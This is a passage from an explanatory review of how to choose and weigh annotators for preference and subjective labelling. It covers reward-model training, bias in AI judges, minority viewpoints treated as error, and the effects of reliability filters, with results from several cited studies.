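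The alternatives did not include always asking the most rational annotator, a rule that is flawed according to the theory. That rule would probably have done well. The gaps in the main simulation averaged only about a quarter of a point and β never exceeded 2, so the most rational annotator was also the most informative for almost every comparison.

Another test used the human ratings of chatbot answers in PRISM. Liu and colleagues sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated a β for each combination, and trained reward models on 5,000 of the comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of two to four answers to every question. The table shows the average human rating, out of 100, of the answers each model picked.

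| What the method chose | Labels in batches of 50 | Labels in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparison and the annotator was significantly better than each alternative, but it beat random choice by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing only the comparison did worse than choosing at random, the reverse of what happened in the simulation. The gains from choosing both were larger on some other tests. On one set of easy comparisons from AlpacaEval, the reward model was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% under random choice.

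PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations, so the records can't show how another group would have rated the same answers. Estimating β also required existing preference labels, which a new project would have to buy first. In a separate test on two other datasets, the method could put any question to any annotator, and it again produced the most accurate reward models, though the annotators were three language models.

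### Where this stands

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe choosing the comparison and the annotator as a single experimental design problem. They note that many methods still give each person the same β for all kinds of questions. Design methods also often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and they say nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

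Gains in simulation may not carry over to real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods for choosing questions, mainly with simulated annotators who were always right. With crowd workers' labels on simulated control tasks, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better when it chose its questions than when it asked random ones. The researchers left choosing between several annotators to future work.

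The most informative label is also not necessarily the most useful one for training a chatbot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality. With reliable annotators, such pairs provide little information about the size of the gap. Yet the resulting datasets matched or beat ordinary ones with as little as a sixth of the labels. A pair with a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one can evidently be good training material even when its label is predictable.

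A more decisive test would let a system choose whom to ask about each comparison, then compare the resulting chatbot with one trained on labels from the most reliable people. None of these papers reports such a test.

### Dividing the work between people and AI labellers

For many projects, the choice is now between a person and a language model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labeling a pair took a person between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while a model trained on 290,000 of the selected pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

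*RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to choose which pairs a person should review. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. If the reward model scores the answer labelled better much higher than the other, the label is probably right, and people check only a tiny sample of such pairs. If it gives the answer labelled worse a higher score, the pair is probably hard or mislabelled, so a person reviews it.

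This works best when the language model's mistakes follow no consistent pattern. If it consistently labels longer answers as better, the reward model will learn the same bias and give high probability to the wrong labels.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, add this kind of bias to the formula:

P(AI judge chooses A) = sigmoid(d + bias)

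The bias can vary between pairs, for example with the difference in length. A small set of human labels, which depend on d alone, helps to separate the bias from d. But if the better answer is also the longer one in most of the selected pairs, we can't tell from the judge's choices whether it is responding to quality or length. A selection rule that doesn't account for this will overestimate how much information the judge's choices provide about people's preferences.

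Their method therefore counts only the information that remains after allowing for the bias. In the simplest case, with one unknown weight for human preferences and one for the bias, the remaining information is A − C²/D, where A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the bias and C is the overlap between them. If A and D are both 10 and C is 8, only 3.6 of A's 10 units remain.

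Du and colleagues tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, using 17 AI judges and 15 different budgets. They measured how far choices made with the resulting reward models fell short of the best ones. On average, this shortfall was 29.1% smaller than with a simpler rule that ignored the bias when selecting pairs. Both versions corrected for the bias afterwards, so the gain came from asking about better pairs. However, the method must first learn the kinds of bias a judge has from earlier human and AI labels. They show that errors at this stage can make it worse than the simpler rule.

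## When annotators differ and nobody is wrong

An annotator can be unreliable only relative to a correct answer. Dawid and Skene's method estimates that answer, IEThresh takes it from the majority, and RGPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, assumes that every pair of chatbot answers has one true preference. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that such models treat disagreement as noise around a single hidden label. But people can read the same joke carefully and still disagree about whether it is offensive. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) named this kind of disagreement "human label variation" and argued that datasets should keep it because it is informative.

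### How agreement scores treat a minority

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the same 100 remarks. Everyone agrees that 25 are harmless and 25 are offensive. The other 50 are jokes about a regional accent, which 80 annotators consistently judge harmless and 20 consistently judge offensive, so the majority answer for every joke is "harmless". The table also shows two people who don't read the remarks.

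| Annotator | Matches majority, 50 plain remarks | Matches majority, 50 jokes | Overall score | Same answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of the 20 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "harmless" | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The 20 annotators get the same score as the coin-flipper and a lower score than the person who calls everything harmless. A confusion matrix would describe their pattern better, but it would still count the pattern as error, because they would appear to mistake two thirds of harmless remarks for offensive ones.

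If the project chooses annotators with probability proportional to their scores, the 20 get 11% of the queries. If it also weights votes by the scores, "offensive" gets only 6% of the weighted vote on the jokes, although 20% of the annotators hold that view. Other rules are harsher. Weighting by log-odds gives no weight to a score of 50%, and if the project always asks the highest scorers, it will never ask the 20 again.

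Reliability scores can also change how people answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants to avoid losing pay. If the 20 learn that answering "offensive" gets them less work, they may stop giving that answer before anyone filters it out.

### Choosing annotators to cover the range of views

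Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, designed a selection method for questions like these. Annotator-Centric Active Learning (ACAL) picks an item, either at random or because the classifier is unsure about it, and then picks one person to label it. The aim is to predict how opinions are spread, so the method never estimates anyone's accuracy. Van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes four ways to pick the person:

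- **Random:** ask anyone available.
- **Label minority:** find the label with the fewest uses so far and ask the person who has used it most.
- **Semantic diversity:** ask the person whose earlier items are least similar in meaning to this one.
- **Representation diversity:** summarise each person by the items and labels they have given, and ask the one who differs most from the others available.

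The tests replayed existing labels from three datasets, covering seven tasks.

| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | 172 | 73 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Whether a tweet expresses care, loyalty or betrayal | 23 | 4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Whether a comment is, for example, dehumanising | 7,807 | 3 |

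Van der Meer and colleagues measured how well the classifier predicted the majority label (F1) and how far its predicted spread of labels was from the real one (Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match). They then calculated both measures for each annotator and averaged them over everyone and over the worst-predicted 10%. The second average follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. A classifier that called all 50 jokes harmless would get a perfect majority score, but the worst-off score would show that it had failed the 20.

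### Where it beat ordinary active learning

ACAL did best on DICES. Ordinary active learning here means collecting every available label for each chosen item. The table shows the better of its two versions.

| Method on DICES | F1, majority label | Distance from real spread | F1, worst-predicted 10% | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all labels | 59.0 | 0.105 | 12.3 | none |
| Ordinary active learning | 59.1 | 0.112 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
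| ACAL, random annotator | 53.2 | 0.100 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| ACAL, label minority | 55.5 | 0.101 | 15.5 | 32.7% |
| ACAL, semantic diversity | 63.1 | 0.098 | 18.4 | 38.2% |
| ACAL, representation diversity | 58.9 | 0.142 | 16.9 | 30.0% |

Semantic diversity beat ordinary active learning on all these measures. But choosing annotators at random saved nearly as many labels and gave most of the improvement for the worst-predicted people. Much of ACAL's advantage therefore seems to come from collecting labels one at a time instead of 73 at a time. The runs also stopped after using about 70% of the labels, so every version was bound to show a saving of about 30%. Even the best version used about 45 labels per conversation.

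The results were weaker on the other datasets. For judging whether tweets express care, ordinary active learning saved up to 12.7% of the labels and ACAL at most 5.6%. The label-minority rule did better on the worst-off F1, raising it to 42.3 from 39.2 with the better version of ordinary active learning. For dehumanising comments, both approaches saved about 60% of the labels and performed about equally well overall, but ordinary active learning predicted individual annotators better. For loyalty, the Twitter task with the most disagreement, training on all the labels matched the worst-predicted annotators' views more closely than ACAL did.

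Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that ACAL needs a large pool of annotators for each item. The total number of annotators matters less, since the hate-speech data had thousands but only about three for any one comment. If 20% of people hold a minority view, three random annotators will include none of them 51% of the time, and no selection rule can then choose one. A live project could ask anyone about any item, so it might gain more than these replays suggest.

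The worst-off F1 on the hate-speech data was zero for every method. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to high disagreement, but each annotator had given only about seven labels, so most would have had just one or two in the test set. With so few test labels, many annotators will score zero by chance.

Looking for unusual views can also make them seem more common than they are. By the end of the DICES runs, the collected labels matched the real level of disagreement on 64% of conversations with random annotators, but only 17% with representation diversity, which overstated the disagreement. If a project asks ten people from each side about the accent jokes, opinion will look evenly split. The project could correct this by weighting the labels if it knew how common each view was. In this example, one label from each side, weighted 4 to 1, would describe the group as well as all 100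 labels.

### Some disagreement is carelessness

Treating every unusual label as an opinion means accepting poor work, and ACAL can even select the annotators who produce it. In the example, the 20 call 75% of remarks offensive. Someone who clicks "offensive" every time would label 100% that way, so the label-minority rule would choose that person first. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that looking for rare labels can make the method too sensitive to noise.

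Ambiguous text and inattentive annotators can produce the same disagreement. In the Setswana project, pairs of students split between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, over three times as often as between "positive" and "neutral". Abdulmumin and colleagues regard this as real ambiguity and would keep those tweets. But these splits became more common in the later batches, when the students also seemed to pay less attention.

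Asking annotators for their reasons is one way to separate the causes of disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, explained each label, and later checked their own explanations and one another's. They rejected some labels as errors, but the 500 items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and 1.28 that their colleagues accepted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that a statistical model with a separate truth for each person fitted these data better than one with a single shared truth.

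### What repeated labels can and can't show

Hidden repeats can show that the 20 annotators aren't guessing, and ten repeats each are enough to detect someone who guesses every answer. Someone who flips a coin has a 1% chance of matching at least nine of their ten earlier answers, while someone who is consistent 95% of the time has a 91% chance.

But repeats miss anyone who always answers "harmless" or always prefers the longer answer. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers had label patterns much like everyone else's, and that the identifiable ones tended to give fixed answers rather than random ones. Gold questions based on the plain remarks would catch people who give fixed answers and clear the 20, but a project that used the majority answer to the jokes as gold would fail the 20 again.

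Inconsistent answers don't prove carelessness either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. Although the expert had invented the labels, the kappa between sessions was only 0.17 to 0.29 for labels, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries. The higher agreement on boundaries makes general inattention an unlikely explanation. This is only one person, but it shows that a strict consistency filter could reject a knowledgeable reader.

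Ratings of chatbot replies raise the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical reply at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed 25 cases to people having no real opinion, 14 to people weighing competing considerations differently each time, and only four to problems such as misreading the task. However, they inferred these causes from the content, so they could not tell a careless rating of a greeting from one by someone who had no opinion about it.

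Repeats are more informative about a project as a whole when it compares how well people agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), scores from different annotators had a correlation of 0.673, while people who scored images again five months later had a correlation of 0.788 with their own earlier scores. In a simple model where each score combines the image, a lasting personal view and temporary variation, the image accounts for about 67% of the variance in scores, the personal view for 12% and temporary variation for 21%. Most of the disagreement between annotators would then be temporary variation, which could include carelessness and honest changes of mind.

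### Estimating care and viewpoint together

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, estimate both by giving each group of annotators its own true label for every item:

P(annotator gives label l) = θ × (1 if l is their group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(l)

θ (theta) is how careful the annotator is, and ξ (xi) describes what they do when careless, such as always clicking the same answer. If the people running the project know that the 20 annotators belong to one group, the annotators' answers match their group's label every time, so the model rates them as careful.

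The main simulation had 150 annotators, split into groups of 80% and 20%, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related models got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one true label per item. The simulated annotators followed NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, so it will probably be less accurate in real projects.

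Small groups need many more labels. A minority of 30% needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15. With five random annotators and a 10% minority, about 59% of items get no label from the minority. NUTMEG doesn't choose annotators, but these gaps are a strong reason to choose them, and Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that every group is covered instead of simply buying more labels.

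On real data, NUTMEG's labels helped classifiers predict how different demographic groups rated politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness, probably because people's views on offensiveness didn't follow the groups. In the example, if the 20 and the whole pool are both half men and half women, each gender still splits 80 to 20, so grouping by gender would make the 20 look careless again.

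*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree with each other, which would put the 20 together whatever their background. But people who click "harmless" every time also agree with each other perfectly, so a project would still need gold questions to tell whether a group shares an opinion or is taking a shortcut.

Even if we knew each group's view perfectly, we would still have to decide which view a chatbot should follow. Liu, Shi and Sun list an average preference, a group's preference and an individual's preference as possible targets, and treat the choice among them as an open problem.

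### Whom reliability filters remove

The best evidence on filtering comes from Fleisig and colleagues, who tested three ways of scoring annotators on two sets of labels in which other checks had already identified the spammers. The sets were a smaller DICES collection with 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, and a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers. Filtering worked best when it removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

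That study measured how much disagreement was lost, but it did not measure which groups of people the filters removed. No published study seems to have done so for preference data, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Munir and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, so an agreement filter could remove the people a remark targets. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained little of people's inconsistency, so a consistency filter may not remove any demographic group more than others. It could still remove a viewpoint, because the inconsistent annotators in their data were more lenient about harmful requests.

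The effect also depends on whether a project removes annotators or samples. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from several countries, removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed checks such as attention tests and reviews of their written reasons. These checks don't require annotators to agree with other people, though reviewing written reasons could disadvantage those who write less fluently. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on which output was better. In the example, that policy would delete every joke and keep all 100 annotators.

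Better evidence would require projects to keep the labels they reject. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had the spammers' answers and several people's labels on each question. A project that kept these, along with any background information annotators agreed to share, could check whether its filter removes annotators from some groups more often than others.
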